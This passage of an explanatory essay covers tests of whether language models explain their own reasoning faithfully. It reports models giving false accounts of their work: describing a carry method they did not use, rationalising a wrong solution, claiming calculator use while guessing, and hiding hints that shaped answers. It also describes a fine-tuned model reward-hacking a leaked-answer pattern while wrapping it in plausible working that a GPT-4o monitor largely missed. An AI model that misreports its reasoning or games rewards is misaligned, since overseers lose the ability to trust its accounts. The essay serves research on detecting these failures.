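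They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two paths as before. The answer was right and the explanation described a valid way to add, but the network had not used that method.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two more cases from the same research. When the model was given a harder problem and a wrong solution to check, it wrote reasoning to support that solution, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from it. Given the same problem without a suggested solution, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph indicated that it had guessed.

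Attribution graphs take expert effort and often fail. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even there, the graph captures only a small part of what the network does, so it may miss a shortcut that the network uses. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reproduced the approach on a simpler mechanism but found hints that different tools of this type may break the same calculation into different parts. A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a graph alone because it changes the output of the original model.

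### Why describing a skill is a separate skill

The addition case follows from how language models learn. Training on sums makes the answer 95 more probable, however the network calculates it. Training on explanations written by people lowers −log p(explanation | sum and answer). People write about carrying the 1, so the model learns to write about it too. Neither kind of training compares the explanation with the calculation inside the network. Even if a network did carry the 1, the same explanation would minimize this loss. Lindsey and colleagues briefly give this account, describing learning to add and learning to explain addition as separate processes.

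A developer who wants a model to describe itself accurately therefore needs a training target that depends on that particular model, which experiments can provide. If adding a hint changes the model's answer, the hint was a cause, and the developer can reward a report that mentions it. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that train models to acknowledge hints in this way, one by Turpin and others (2025) and one by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts (2026). Young describes another approach, which rewards consistent reasoning during fine-tuning and narrows the gap between what models state and what they do.

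A model trained this way could earn the reward by mentioning every hint it sees, whether or not the hint affected its answer. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers may optimise for mentions of hints instead of accurate accounts of how the model reached its answer. A fair test should include hints that the model ignored and count any claim to have followed them as an error.

Models that haven't been trained to report what influenced their answers do so unevenly. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who tested only harmful hints would have judged its reports excellent. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a false thought into a model's reasoning, such as that it should leave Einstein out of its answer, and examines whether the model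 discloses the influence. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts changed the models' answers, and the models tended not to disclose them.

*Would this change your answer?* tests explanations on ordinary requests instead of ones with planted hints. An explanation implies predictions about what the model would do if the request were different, so researchers can change the request and check. Some reasoning traces gave no false reason but left out so much that a reader couldn't have predicted what the model did. Interpretability tools brought no improvement on Qwen3-8B, even with its written reasoning switched on, so at least for this model, these tools did not yet make up for poor self-description.

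### Matching the tests to the four questions

The table shows how each test relates to the opening section's four questions: where the answer comes from, whether the trace is sound, whether the trace is faithful, and whether the model can justify the answer. It also includes step grading for comparison.

| Test | Access needed | Source of the answer | Soundness | Faithfulness | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
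| Changed questions | Answers | Yes, for the features changed | No | Only with the trace as well | No |
| Planted hints | Answers and traces | Yes, for the planted hint | No | Partly: finds omissions | No |
| Edited traces | Ability to edit traces | Partly: trace or no trace | No | Partly: finds unused traces | No |
| Early commitment | Token probabilities | Warning sign only | No | Warning sign only | No |
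| Graphs and interventions | Weights | Yes, where the method works | No | Yes, where the method works | No |
| Step grading | Traces | No | Yes, as far as the judge is reliable | No | Only if applied to new explanations |
| Asking afterwards | Answers | No | No | No | Yes, if someone checks the reply |

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a hidden pattern: each question's number was also its answer. The original model couldn't exploit this pattern. During training, the fine-tuned model's reward rose above that of a copy trained without the pattern, so a developer who watched only answer accuracy would have preferred the model with the shortcut.

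When Zhang and colleagues removed the question number or made it misleading, the model failed, which showed that its answers had depended on the number. The test needed no access to the model beyond its answers, but someone had to suspect the numbering first.

If nobody does, the developer might have a second model read the traces. GPT-4o did this with an F1 score of 0.622. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that were shortcuts) and recall (the share of shortcuts that were flagged). This is a poor score, because flagging every trace would score 0.667 if half of the traces were shortcuts. The trained model had learned to surround the leaked answer with plausible working, so a reader who sees only the working has little evidence of the shortcut.

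Forcing early answers does much better. The commitment score reached an F1 of 0.904 on the same task, and it ranked a randomly chosen shortcut trace above a randomly chosen faithful one 87% of the time. The score doesn't identify the cue, but the developer can take the questions on which the model commits earliest, look for what they have in common, and try removing it.

The next test would be to edit the trace. For question 42, whose answer is 42, a line of the working could be changed so that it leads to 57. If the model still answers 42, the working did not determine the answer. If it answers 57, the answer does depend on the working, but the question number may still be acting through the trace by steering each step towards 42. Rewriting the trace from successive points could locate where that happens.

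With access to the model's weights, the developer could look for features that carry the question number to the answer and replace them with those for another number. If the model then gives the other number's answer, though the question's text is unchanged, the developer knows that the model relies on the question number and which features carry it to the answer.

Finally, the developer could ask the model to justify the answer 42, but even a valid derivation would not show that the model can solve the next problem without the numbers.
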